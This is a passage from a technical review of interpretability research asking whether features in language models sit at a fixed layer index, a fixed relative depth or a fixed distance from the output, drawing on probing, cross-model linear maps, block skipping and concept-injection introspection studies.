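Powerful probes make flat curves more likely. Henry compared logistic regression, a standard trained probe, with a simpler method based on the difference between averages, using 102 combinations of model and concept. At the one layer tested for each combination, logistic regression separated the test examples perfectly in 67% of cases, compared with 17% for the simpler method. If several layers reach a perfect score, the curve has no single peak. A weaker probe or harder examples can produce a single peak, but its location will then depend on the probe or examples chosen.

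### Concepts that form over several intervals

Henry's work on concept probes from May 2026, revised that August, replaces the single best layer with intervals. It tracks a separation score that requires no training:

S(k) = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(V₊ + V₋))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average states with and without the concept, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within the two groups. The score is high when the averages are far apart relative to the spread within each group. Henry cautions that two layers with the same score can differ in how well a classifier can separate the groups.

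Henry divided the curve of S(k) into regions at the low points between its peaks and found an average of 2.20 regions per concept per model. In the 48-block GPT-2 XL, for example, the score for credibility had a small peak at layer 9 and a much larger one at layer 45, counting from zero. The average cosine between the concept directions at early and late peaks was only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Henry leaves open whether these directions represent two different features or one that gradually rotates.

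Counting peaks can test whether a deeper network's curve is a stretched version of a shallower one's, because stretching moves peaks apart without changing their number. Henry found an average of 3.1 regions per concept in Pythia 160M, which has 12 blocks, but 10 regions for seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, or about 1.4 per concept. The detector requires peaks to be at least two layers apart, which should make it harder to find many of them in a shallow model. Stretching therefore doesn't explain the difference between these two models. But they come from different families, so the difference could have nothing to do with depth.

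The location of a peak also depends on the examples. In the first version of Henry's paper, the main credibility peak in GPT-2 XL was at layer 29. After Henry rebuilt the dataset, the peak in the same model was at layer 45, a shift of a third of the network. When Henry replaced sentences written by one language model with a set from 14 models, individual peaks in four test models moved by a median of about 9.4 percentage points of depth, or between four and five blocks in a 48-block model.

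Even two halves of the same dataset can give different handoff layers. Henry defines the handoff layer as the first layer after a region ends, or the last layer of the model if the region extends that far. In seven models from several families, the two halves gave the same handoff layer for 6 to 14 of the 17 concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, they gave the same layer for only 3 of 16.

### How one family can show opposite trends

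When a concept has several regions, the choice of which one represents it can change how depth appears to vary with model size. Henry reports that, across the eight main Pythia models, the average relative depth of the handoff layer falls with model size when the earliest region represents each concept, but rises under two other conventions. Neither trend is steady from one model to the next.

As models get deeper, the fixed-index hypothesis predicts that relative depth will fall, and the output-distance hypothesis predicts that it will rise. Someone who reported only one convention could therefore claim support for either hypothesis from the same activations. Model size is also an imperfect stand-in for depth here, because the 1B model has fewer blocks than the 410M model.

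Both trends could be real if the two conventions measure different events. For example, an early region might hand off at k = 5 in every model, and a late region two blocks before the output. Between a 12-block and a 36-block model, the relative depth of the early handoff would then fall from 0.42 to 0.14, while that of the late handoff would rise from 0.83 to 0.94. But Henry's segmentation always extends the last region to the final layer, so a convention that often selects the last region will produce late handoffs regardless of the model. Henry makes no claim about scale from these results.

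A similar problem arises when comparing layers within one model. Henry removed concept directions from the residual stream and measured how well the final layer still separated the concept. Removing the directions at the handoff layers worked better than removing them at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak, and a later change leaves fewer blocks to restore the concept. When Henry compared the handoff layers with other layers at similar depths, the handoff layers did better in only 263 cases (53%), close to chance. Their advantage over the peaks probably came mostly from being later in the network.

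### Why the axis is part of the hypothesis

Studies of several models often plot their curves on an axis from 0 to 1, or give depths as percentages, as Henry does. This divides k by L before anyone has tested whether k/L is the right coordinate. All the curves then start and end at the same places, and a moderate difference in between is easy to overlook. For example, if a 36-block model and a 64-block model both peak at k = 8, they fit the fixed-index hypothesis exactly. On the 0-to-1 axis, however, the peaks are at 0.22 and 0.13, less than a tenth of the plot's width apart, and a reader could take them for the same place.

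Averaging the curves of several models at each percentage of depth makes the problem worse. If a sharp peak stays at the same layer index in models of different depths, it falls at a different percentage in each, so the average spreads it into a broad hump. The averaged curve then no longer shows that the index was fixed, which would have been evidence against using percentages.

Relative depth can also affect how researchers label results before they plot them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar activations into clusters and had a language model name each one. The naming instructions called the studied model's predicted next tokens a "secondary signal" for clusters below 40% of the depth, but said to "weight them heavily" from 70% onwards. The names could therefore become more output-related at the same relative depth in every model, even if the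 clusters didn't, so a count of output-related names by layer would reflect the instructions as well as the models. The study's separate classification of clusters as grammatical or meaning-based doesn't have this problem, because the instructions for that task did not include the depth.

The remedy is to plot the same data against k, k/L and L − k and compare how well the curves align. A calculation can make the comparison less subjective. Let a point at layer k of the shallower model, with L1 blocks, correspond to layer c + dk of the deeper one, with L2 blocks. Each hypothesis then fixes the shift c and the stretch d:

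| Hypothesis | Shift c | Stretch d |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed index | 0 | 1 |
| Relative depth | 0 | L2/L1 |
| Output distance | L2 − L1 | 1 |

For each row, one can compute the average squared difference between the two curves. The comparison should use the same layers of the shallower model for every row, preferably a window around the feature of interest. Otherwise the ends of the curves can determine which row fits best, because curves often agree there for trivial reasons. Resampling the examples then shows how often each hypothesis gives the best alignment. Fitting c and d freely is also useful, since the best values may not match any row.

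### The English–Mandarin peaks in Qwen3

Specht and colleagues also provide layer numbers for a direct test. They wanted to know where a model represents an English sentence and its Mandarin translation in the same way. At each layer, they clustered the activations of a mixed set of English and Mandarin text. They then took 5,000 translated sentence pairs and calculated how each sentence's tokens were distributed over the clusters. If p and q are the distributions for the two sentences in a pair, their overlap is

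Σ min(p(c), q(c))

summed over all clusters c. Unrelated sentences also overlap somewhat, because some clusters are active for almost any text. To correct for this, Specht and colleagues shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times and subtracted the average overlap of the mismatched pairs. The layer where the remaining excess was largest is the peak.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 blocks, and Qwen3-32B has 64. Other numbers in the paper agree with these counts. For one similarity measure, the share of layers that most resembled an immediate neighbour was 0.944 (34 of 36) in the 4B model and 0.969 (62 of 64) in the 32B model. The paper numbers layers from zero and records the output of each block, so k is the reported layer plus one.

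| Model | Blocks | Reported layer | k | Relative depth | Distance from output | Peak excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 7 | 8 | 0.22 | 28 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8 | 9 | 0.25 | 27 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 10 | 11 | 0.17 | 53 | 0.082 |

If the peak keeps the same index as in the two 36-block models, it should be at k = 8 or 9 in the 32B model. If it keeps the same relative depth, it should be at 14.2 or 16, and if it keeps the same distance from the output, at 36 or 37. The observed peak is at 11, between the first two predictions and somewhat closer to the fixed-index one. This rules out a fixed distance from the output for this measurement. Starting from the average of the two smaller models, the peak moves by about 0.09 blocks for each block added, compared with 0 for a fixed index and 0.24 for a fixed relative depth.

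This could be because the first six or so blocks do the same work in every Qwen3 model, and only the later work spreads over more blocks in deeper models. A peak about 9% of the way through the remaining blocks would then fit the numbers, but two depths are too few to test this explanation.

The gaps are also small compared with the likely error. The peaks in the two 36-block models are one block apart, which depth can't explain. The 32B model's peak is two or three blocks from the fixed-index prediction and three to five from the relative-depth prediction. It is also the lowest of the three peaks, and the clustering at each layer used a single random seed, so a small change in the curve could move it. The 32B model is also wider, so depth may not be the only cause of the difference. The result is good evidence against output distance but only weakly distinguishes fixed index from relative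 depth.

The spread of the curve can be measured by its equivalent width, which is the sum of the excess over all layers divided by its peak. This is the number of layers the excess would cover if it stayed at its maximum. The average excess that Specht and colleagues report gives a width of about 15 blocks in each 36-block model and 31 in the 64-block one, or 0.41, 0.42 and 0.48 of the depth. The region of sharing therefore roughly doubled in length, while the peak moved by only two or three blocks. These widths are approximate because layers with a negative excess reduce the total. Still, reporting only the peak would favour fixed index, while reporting the width would favour relative depth.

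Comparisons with other model families in the study can mislead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 blocks, the peak was at k = 3, or 29 blocks from the output. That is close to the 28 and 27 blocks in the smaller Qwen3 models, but the 32B model's peak was 53 blocks from the output, so the distance is not constant across models. In GPT-2, the peak was at k = 6, but the excess there was only 0.004. Every curve has a highest point, even when the model shows almost no sign of the property, so a peak's location is meaningful only if the peak reaches a minimum height.

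### Comparing every layer of two networks

A probe locates one property at a time. To compare two whole networks, one can instead try to predict the states of one from the states of the other:

1. Run the same text through both models and save the state after every block. If the models share a tokenizer, their token positions match.
2. For each layer i of the shallower model and each layer j of the deeper one, fit a matrix M and a vector b so that M h(i) + b is as close as possible to the deeper model's h(j).
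3. Measure the squared error on new text and divide it by the variance of h(j). Without this step, late layers may look hard to predict simply because the residual stream is longer there.
4. Plot the errors as a grid, with i on the horizontal axis and j on the vertical axis.

Qwen2.5 includes models with 28 and 48 blocks. Counting the embeddings, a comparison between two such models has 29 × 49 = 1,421 maps. Each hypothesis predicts a different line of low error across the grid:

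| Hypothesis | Line | Path across the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed index | j = i | Slope 1 from the input corner, ending at j = 28 |
| Relative depth | j = 1.71i | A diagonal from the input corner to the output corner |
| Output distance | j = i + 20 | Slope 1 from j = 20 into the output corner |

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted such maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model that had been trained independently and shared a vocabulary. Layers at the same relative depth mapped best to each other, forming a diagonal pattern. Csordás et al. conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers instead of using the extra layers for something new. Their layer-skipping experiments led them to a similar view.

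The diagonal is evidence for relative depth, because the model's designers didn't match the layers and a line of slope 1 could have appeared over much of the grid. But the method favors relative depth at the corners. Both embeddings identify the current token and both final states have to predict the next one, so any two competent models with the same vocabulary should match fairly well near the input and output corners. A continuous band that joins those corners will resemble a diagonal, so the informative part is its path through the interior.

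The best match between two models can look diagonal even if the blocks at each end don't stretch with depth. If the first three and last three blocks do the same work in models of 28 and 48 blocks, and only the middle stretches, the best match would have a slope of 1 for the first three blocks, about 1.9 through the middle, and 1 again at the end. That path is never more than about two blocks from the straight diagonal. Each block only adds to the stream, so neighbouring layers have similar states, and the resulting wide band of low error can hide such a small deviation. A diagonal pattern can therefore be evidence against a fixed layer index or a fixed distance from the output in the middle of the network, without showing that the ends stretch too.

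The result also comes from only one pair of models. A good linear map shows only that one state contains information about another. Two layers could both represent the topic of the text while their blocks compute different things. Csordás and colleagues measured the maps' prediction error but didn't test them causally. One such test would be to insert the mapped state into the deeper model at layer j, run the remaining blocks, and check whether the output stays close to normal.

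The point inside the network where updates begin to strengthen the residual stream offers another check. In Hu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 results on HellaSwag, this point was at k = 17 in both 28-block models and at k = 28 in the 48-block model. Given the 17 in the smaller models, the diagonal (equal relative depth) predicts 29 in the 48-block model, fixed index predicts 17, and fixed distance from the output predicts 37. The observed 28 is close to the diagonal's prediction, although the same measure was less consistent on school arithmetic.

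### Comparing networks by their clusters

Linear maps can miss nonlinear structure, and they are hard to use when two models split text into different tokens. Specht and colleagues compared layers by their clusters instead. For each layer, they calculated how similar the cluster memberships of every pair of tokens were, then checked how closely these similarities matched between two layers. The alignment score is 1 when the similarities are identical.

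Comparing a model with itself is a useful check before applying such a score to two models. Specht and colleagues found that a layer's closest match under their score was almost always a neighbouring layer. A common linear measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), did nearly as well on this check, but its grid of scores for Qwen3-8B was almost uniform from about layer 6 to the end. Layers in that range matched each other about equally well, so there was no line of best matches whose slope one could measure.

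Specht and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, and both grids had a broad diagonal band. The first comparison can't distinguish the three hypotheses, because the 4B and 8B models both have 36 blocks and all three hypotheses predict j = i. In the second comparison, both models had an early band, a broad middle block and a smaller region near the output, and the main difference was that the middle block was longer in the 32B model. A network with fixed ends and a stretching middle would produce this pattern. But the description comes from looking at the grid, not from measuring the length of each part, so the ends could have grown as well.

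The score treats two tokens that belong to no cluster as almost perfectly similar, because their memberships are all near zero. Many tokens are unclustered, so this could contribute to the diagonal. The share of tokens in clusters fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones in all the models. If that decline followed relative depth, layers at the same relative depth would have similar shares of unclustered tokens and might score well for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison with only the tokens that belong to a cluster in both layers would show how much this matters.

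Alignment between families was much weaker. The grid for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had only a faint diagonal and a middle block. These models have 32 and 36 blocks, so the three predicted lines are never more than four blocks apart, and even a sharp diagonal would hardly have distinguished them. Clusters based mainly on grammar remained common through the first two thirds of Qwen3-8B (to about k = 24) but only the first half of Llama (to about k = 16). These points are about 12 and 16 blocks from the output, so they differ in absolute layer, relative depth and distance from the output.

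## Measuring where a layer matters with skipping, patching and injection

A probe or a linear map can find information at a layer even if the rest of the network never uses it. To find out whether a layer matters, a researcher has to change the computation there and measure the effect on the output. That effect has to pass through the later blocks to reach the output, so these experiments can favour the output-distance hypothesis by construction.

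### What each intervention locates

| Intervention | Procedure | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, or skipping | Leave out block b, so that h(b) = h(b − 1) | Later blocks or the output need what block b adds |
| Swapping | Run block b + 1 before block b | The order of the two blocks matters |
| Patching | Replace a state, or one block's output, with the one from another run | That state or output carries a difference between the runs |
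| Injection | Add a vector to the state at layer k | A signal entering at layer k can still change the output |

A small effect is harder to interpret, because later blocks may make up for the loss of a deleted block even if it was doing useful work.

Patching a whole state also has fixed endpoints. At k = L, replacing the state at the last position completely replaces the prediction, while replacing it at any earlier position has no effect on the prediction because no attention sublayer remains to carry the change to the last position. Influence must therefore move from the earlier tokens to the last one at some layer in the network. That layer is informative, but a threshold close to either endpoint can produce a constant distance from the output, as it can with a lens.

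### Deleting and swapping blocks

Lad and colleagues deleted each block in turn and swapped each neighbouring pair in four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 blocks and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. They ran a million tokens through each altered model and compared its predictions with the original model's. The models kept 72% to 95% of their top-1 accuracy without further training. The middle blocks were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one.

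Deleting or swapping the first block severely damaged every model's predictions, which spread over many tokens instead of collapsing onto one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first block extends the embedding by converting each token's vector into the form that later blocks use.

The first block is 11 blocks from the output in the smallest GPT-2 model and 47 in the largest, so a constant distance from the output can't explain this result. If the fragile region kept its relative size, it would grow from one block out of 12 to four out of 48. Lad and colleagues report catastrophic damage for the first block only, which fits the fixed-index hypothesis better. But they also describe early blocks in general as more sensitive than middle ones, and this region of milder sensitivity could still span more blocks in deeper models.

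The effect of swapping the last two blocks depends on the model family. The swap was also catastrophic in some models, but it left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

### Which of the four stages depend on depth

Lad and colleagues combine these results with lenses, probes and measurements of individual neurons to propose four stages:

- In detokenization, early blocks combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. For example, an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B joins the pieces of words such as "refurbishments".
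- In feature engineering, blocks build up information about meaning, while the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
- In prediction ensembling, many neurons together raise the scores of plausible next tokens.
- In residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become more common and the prediction narrows.

Detokenization doesn't end at a definite layer. Attention to nearby tokens declines gradually, and Lad and colleagues give no threshold for when the stage is over, so no one can yet compare this boundary across depths.

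They place the start of prediction ensembling around the midpoint, where neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens begin to appear in 16 models. The midpoint of a 12-block model is k = 6. In a 48-block model, k = 6 is an eighth of the way through, and six blocks from the output is seven eighths of the way through. "Around the midpoint" is too vague to distinguish k = L/2 from k = L/2 − 2, but it counts against both of those positions in the 48-block model.

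The swapping experiment gives more direct evidence for this boundary. Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL have similar numbers of parameters, but Pythia has 24 blocks and GPT-2 XL has 48. After each swap, Lad and colleagues compared the output of a feed-forward sublayer with the normal output of the sublayer it had replaced. The similarity fell sharply about halfway through both models, around k = 12 in Pythia and k = 24 in GPT-2 XL. Given the drop at k = 12 in Pythia, the fixed-index hypothesis predicts k = 12 in GPT-2 XL and the output-distance hypothesis predicts k = 36. Relative depth fits much better, although this is a comparison of two curves by eye, from models in different families.

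The start of residual sharpening has been plotted only against relative depth. The density of neurons that raise token scores peaks at roughly 85% of the depth and falls in the final 10%. In a 12-block model, 85% is about two blocks from the output, and in a 48-block model it is about seven. If the peak stayed two blocks from the output, it would be at 96% in the deeper model. A single percentage for all the models can't show whether the peak stays at the same relative depth or the same distance from the output, but locating it separately in each GPT-2 model could. Lad and colleagues also say that neurons that lower scores are concentrated in "the final few layers", which is a claim about distance from the output.

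In another experiment on sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran each block in a stretch of five twice. Repeating a stretch in the second half of the model made predictions more confident. They plotted this result against the relative depth at which the stretch began. Five blocks are about a fifth of a 24-block model but only a tenth of a 48-block one, so here too, the same position on the axis represents a larger change to the shallower model.

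Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and say that several stages can share a layer. The evidence so far supports a fixed first block and a midpoint that moves with depth, but it does not settle the other two boundaries.

### Skipping blocks in Llama 3.1 70B

Deletion shows how much the output needs a block, but not which later blocks use its result. Csordás and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without block s, and recorded what each later block j wrote in both runs. If u(j) is the normal update and ū(j) is the update after the skip, the effect on block j is

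‖u(j) − ū(j)‖ / ‖u(j)‖

They took the largest value over all tokens in ten school arithmetic problems. The maximum picks up blocks that matter only occasionally, but a single unusual token can determine the result.

Skipping a block in the first half of the network changed what later blocks computed much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the late blocks were about as important for the output as the early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half makes mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

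To separate a block's effect on the current token from its effect on later ones, they then skipped the block only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Blocks in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few near the very top. So the first half seems to produce results that later tokens use, while the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

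Some of this decline is guaranteed, because the change can reach later positions only through attention in the remaining blocks, and skipping the last block can't affect them at all. But the effect is already small around the middle, with about 40 blocks still to come, so a shortage of blocks is unlikely to explain the drop. Other measurements change near the same place: updates become smaller relative to the residual stream, they begin to strengthen it instead of partly erasing it, and the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction.

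The last few blocks also differ from the rest because their updates become larger again relative to the stream. This could come from a closing stage with a fixed number of blocks or from one that takes up a fixed share of the network, and results from one 80-block model aren't enough to tell which it is.

The middle is easier to test. In the 32-block Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state, to see how far into the network the answer depended on that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and the second half had little effect. If the change in the 80-block model is at k = 40, a 32-block model has no layer with the same index or the same distance from the output. Finding the change in the smaller model therefore favours relative depth, as the linear maps between Qwen models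 did. That assumes the two procedures detect the same change, and the result for the smaller model comes from a few prompts.

### When too few blocks remain

Injection experiments often find that a signal changes the model's answer only when it is added early. Turning the signal into an answer may take several blocks, and a late injection may leave too few of them, so this result does not show that the model processes the signal in the early layers.

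Suppose that injections in a 32-block model work up to k = 20 and fail after that. Perhaps block 21 performs the computation, and a signal added later does not pass through that block. Or perhaps any 12 blocks can perform the computation, and a signal added at k = 21 has only 11 left. The last successful injection is at k = 20 in both cases.

The difference matters when L changes. If the work always takes 12 blocks, the last successful injection will be 12 blocks from the output in every model. A researcher who measured only where injections stop working would find that this layer rises with L at a slope of 1, even though no computation is tied to the output.

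To separate these explanations, the researcher has to vary the layer where the signal enters independently of the layer where the answer is read. If any 12 blocks can compute the answer, injecting the signal four blocks later makes the answer readable four blocks later. If the computation needs a particular block, the answer becomes readable at the same layer for every injection before that block.

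Repeating the experiment in a deeper model shows how the number of blocks needed, or the position of the particular block, changes with the model's depth. The table gives the predictions for models with 32 and 64 blocks. "Readable" is the first k at which the answer appears after an injection at k = 4.

| What turns the signal into an answer | Last success, L = 32 | Readable, L = 32 | Last success, L = 64 | Readable, L = 64 |
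|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 12 blocks | 20 | 16 | 52 | 16 |
| Any blocks making up 3/8 of the depth | 20 | 16 | 40 | 28 |
| One block with a fixed index | 20 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| One block at a fixed relative depth | 20 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| One block at a fixed distance from the output | 20 | 21 | 52 | 53 |

In the deeper model, the last successful injection is at k = 52 under two of these accounts, and at k = 40 or 41 under two others. The accounts are easy to tell apart by the layer where the answer becomes readable.

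The choice of readout can still distort the result. With a logit lens, a late conversion step can make the answer readable at the same layer for every injection, as if one particular block had computed it. A probe trained at each layer would avoid this. Alternatively, one can keep the model's output as the readout and disable each later block in turn, repeating this for several injection layers.

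A vector of fixed length has less effect in late layers, where states are longer, so scaling it to the typical length of the state at each layer also makes the injections more comparable.

### Detecting an injected concept

Several recent studies add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and then ask whether the model detects an "injected thought". They mainly test whether models can report on their own internal states, but they also report the layers at which an injection works or its effect becomes readable.

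In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models this way. To make the vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average state for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept and reported an injection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model.

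With injections at even later layers, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes denied detecting anything, mentioned the concept, and only then reported an injection. This could be because late injections leave too few blocks to detect them, while each word the model writes goes back in at the embedding and passes through the whole network. But the model could also have inferred the injection from its own odd choice of word.

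The two-thirds peak has another possible explanation. Lindsey calculated each vector at the layer where it was injected, so a layer could do well because the model represents concepts clearly there or because the blocks after it process them well. Lindsey acknowledges that the result reflects both.

The peak also depends on the task. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but adding the word's vector to the model's earlier states often made it say the word was intentional. This worked best slightly past the halfway point, and the layer two thirds of the way through was not effective. Both peaks come from the same network and the same kind of vector, so changing the task alone can move the best layer considerably.

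Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested separately whether a model detects an injected concept and whether it can identify that concept. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 blocks. The model detected injections best in the middle layers. To test identification, they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to name the concept. It did this more successfully when the injection was closer to the late layers.

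The rise is unsurprising, because a "bread" vector added near the output can push the model directly towards the word "bread". But the rise also shows that a late injection can reach the output even when detection fails, so the failure must come from something detection requires, such as a certain block or a certain number of steps.

Macar and colleagues provide part of the evidence needed to choose between these. They injected concepts at layer 29 and at layer 37, then replaced the output of each later feed-forward sublayer, one at a time, with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect both times. For injections at layer 37, it cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only layer whose feed-forward output noticeably raised detection when they patched it into a run without an injection.

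The important site was therefore 16 blocks after one injection and 8 blocks after the other. If detection needed a fixed number of steps, the site should have moved eight blocks later along with the injection. It stayed at layer 45, which is good evidence that a particular layer matters in this model. That layer isn't the whole mechanism, because more than half of the detections still occurred without its normal output. Features sensitive to the injected concept were most common at layer 38, immediately after an injection at layer 37, and that part of the process might well move with the injection.

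### Early injections in Llama 3.1 8B

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported apparent success at much earlier layers in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks. The researchers first asked the model whether it had detected an injection and compared its preference for "yes" over "no" with and without one. Strong injections at layer 0 gave 97.3% accuracy, but they also pushed the model towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical, at 3.19 and 3.22 on the scale of token scores. Without the control question, a researcher would have concluded that detection happens at layer 0.

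They then used tasks where a general push towards "yes" wouldn't help. When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). When they injected vectors of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). The model succeeded at both tasks when the injection was at layers 0 to 5 and failed when it was at layer 15 or later.

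Hahami and colleagues attribute the failures at late layers to having too few blocks left after the injection. To show how the answer develops, they injected at layer 2, used five sentences instead of ten, and applied the logit lens to later layers. Accuracy was 28% at layer 4, close to the 20% expected by chance. It rose to 60% by layer 12 and levelled off at 72% by layer 20. They conclude that the model needs 10 to 15 blocks to produce an answer.

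Their results suggest that this can't be the full explanation. In the task with ten sentences, accuracy had already fallen to chance for injections at layer 11, which leave 20 blocks, although the early injection needed only about 18 blocks to reach its highest accuracy. The tasks differ slightly, but a shortage of blocks shouldn't cause complete failure when 20 remain.

They also suggest that later blocks weaken the signal, and they measured it fading after an injection at layer 2. But a signal added at layer 2 passes through more blocks than one added at layer 20, so fading alone would make early injections less successful than late ones.

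That leaves at least two possibilities. One is that particular early blocks move the signal from the sentence to the position where the model answers. After injections at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention towards the right sentence, and average accuracy by this measure stayed between 67% and 97% in layers 4 to 8 before declining. But all these injections were at layer 2, so the heads in layers 3 to 8 may respond either because of their place in the network or because they come soon after the injection. Injecting at layer 10 and checking the heads in layer 11 would help distinguish these explanations.

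Alternatively, the late injections may have been too weak. Hahami and colleagues gave every vector the same length before multiplying it by a chosen strength. Late injections still failed at strengths up to 20, but whether that is strong enough depends on how long the state vectors are at those layers.

### A signal that weakens near the output

The output may understate what happens inside the network. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 blocks, while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it had detected an injection. The model could answer correctly only by using what it had stored about the earlier tokens.

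With a plain prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" at the output only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The logit lens showed a much larger difference inside the network. The difference appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. It then weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone who looked only at the output could conclude that the injection had failed.

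Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. This information was easiest to recover around layer 62 of 64. In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 80 blocks each, the peak was at layer 78. They describe the peak as scaling with depth, which is broadly true but doesn't settle how it scales. In an 80-block model, the equivalent of layer 62 of 64 is layer 77.5 if relative depth is constant and layer 78 if distance from the output is constant, so the result rules out a fixed index but can't separate the other two hypotheses.

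The signal's appearance around layer 48 is less useful for now, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues always injected over roughly the middle third of the layers (26 to 53 in the deeper models). If the signal appears a fixed number of blocks after the injection ends, it will seem to follow relative depth largely because they scaled the injection range with the model's depth.

### The results in three coordinates

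The table converts the main results to the same coordinates. Hahami et al. and Macar et al. number blocks from zero and inject after the named layer, so k is their layer number plus one. Pearson-Vogel et al. use layer numbers up to 64 in the 64-block model, so their layer numbers already equal k. Anthropic hasn't published the number of blocks in Claude Opus 4.1.

| Study | Blocks | Result | k | Relative depth | Distance from output |
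|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | unknown | Best injection for detecting a concept | unknown | about 0.67 | unknown |
| Lindsey | unknown | Best injection for claiming a word as intended | unknown | just over 0.5 | unknown |
| Macar and colleagues | 62 | Best injection for detecting and naming a concept | 38 | 0.61 | 24 |
| Macar and colleagues | 62 | Most important feed-forward sublayer | 46 | 0.74 | 16 |
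| Hahami and colleagues | 32 | Injections that work | 1 to 6 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 31 to 26 |
| Hahami and colleagues | 32 | Injections that fail on both tasks | 16 onwards | 0.50 onwards | 16 or fewer |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 64 | First sign of detection | about 48 | 0.75 | about 16 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 64 | Concept easiest to identify | 62 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 80 | Concept easiest to identify | 78 | 0.975 | 2 |

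The number 16 appears three times in the last column, in models with 32, 62 and 64 blocks. This is not strong support for the output-distance hypothesis, because the three rows describe different things: an injection that comes too late, a sublayer that affects detection, and the first layer where a lens shows a result. There is no reason to expect these to be at the same place even within one network.

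Comparing only injection layers doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks place different demands on the network. Lindsey kept the vector in place while the model answered, so the signal was already present at the position that produced the answer. Hahami and colleagues added it only to an earlier sentence, so attention had to move the signal to the answer position first. The studies also constructed and scaled their vectors differently, so a strength of 4 is not the same across studies.

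The models also differ in training. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B, before training as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In the trained model, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. If a study counts every layer above a fixed success rate, a change of that size could widen the range of successful layers even if the computation stayed in the same place.

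Of the studies compared, Lindsey's and Macar and colleagues' used the most similar tasks, and they found peaks at relative depths of about 0.67 and 0.61. These results are compatible with the relative-depth hypothesis, but we can't calculate what the absolute-layer and distance-from-output hypotheses predict without knowing how many blocks Claude Opus 4.1 has.

A better test would repeat the layer-45 experiment in another Gemma 3 model, such as the 12B version, which has 48 blocks. If the same sublayer matters for detection in that model, its output should be at k = 46 if it keeps its index, about k = 36 if it keeps its relative depth, or k = 32 if it keeps its distance from the output. The smaller model would first have to detect injections reliably, and each injection would have to come before all three candidate layers.

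## Training or editing networks to change their depth

The two Gemma models in that test also differ in width, so either depth or width could explain even a clear result. To isolate the effect of depth, a researcher has to train networks that differ only in depth. This is very expensive for large language models, but small networks are cheap enough to train by the dozen. On an artificial task, the researcher also knows in advance which intermediate steps lead to the correct answer.

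### Designing a depth sweep

The advice for comparing published models still applies, including writing down the predictions first and comparing checkpoints with equal loss. A researcher who trains the networks can also choose a task with several known steps in a known order, which gives more than one landmark to follow. A good sweep might use three depths, such as 8, 16 and 32 blocks, with four random seeds at each. All twelve networks would have the same width and train on the same data in the same order, but the researcher would tune the learning rate separately for each depth.

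If locations vary by two blocks between runs, the 95% interval on the slope would be about ±0.13 for these twelve networks and ±0.17 for the eight Pythia models. The deeper networks would still have more parameters unless the researcher also narrowed their feed-forward sublayers, as Petty and colleagues did.

### A grammar with a known solution

The closest existing experiment is in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues wanted to explain why multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation most similarly in their middle layers, so they invented pairs of languages with a partly shared grammar and trained small transformers on them to predict the next token.

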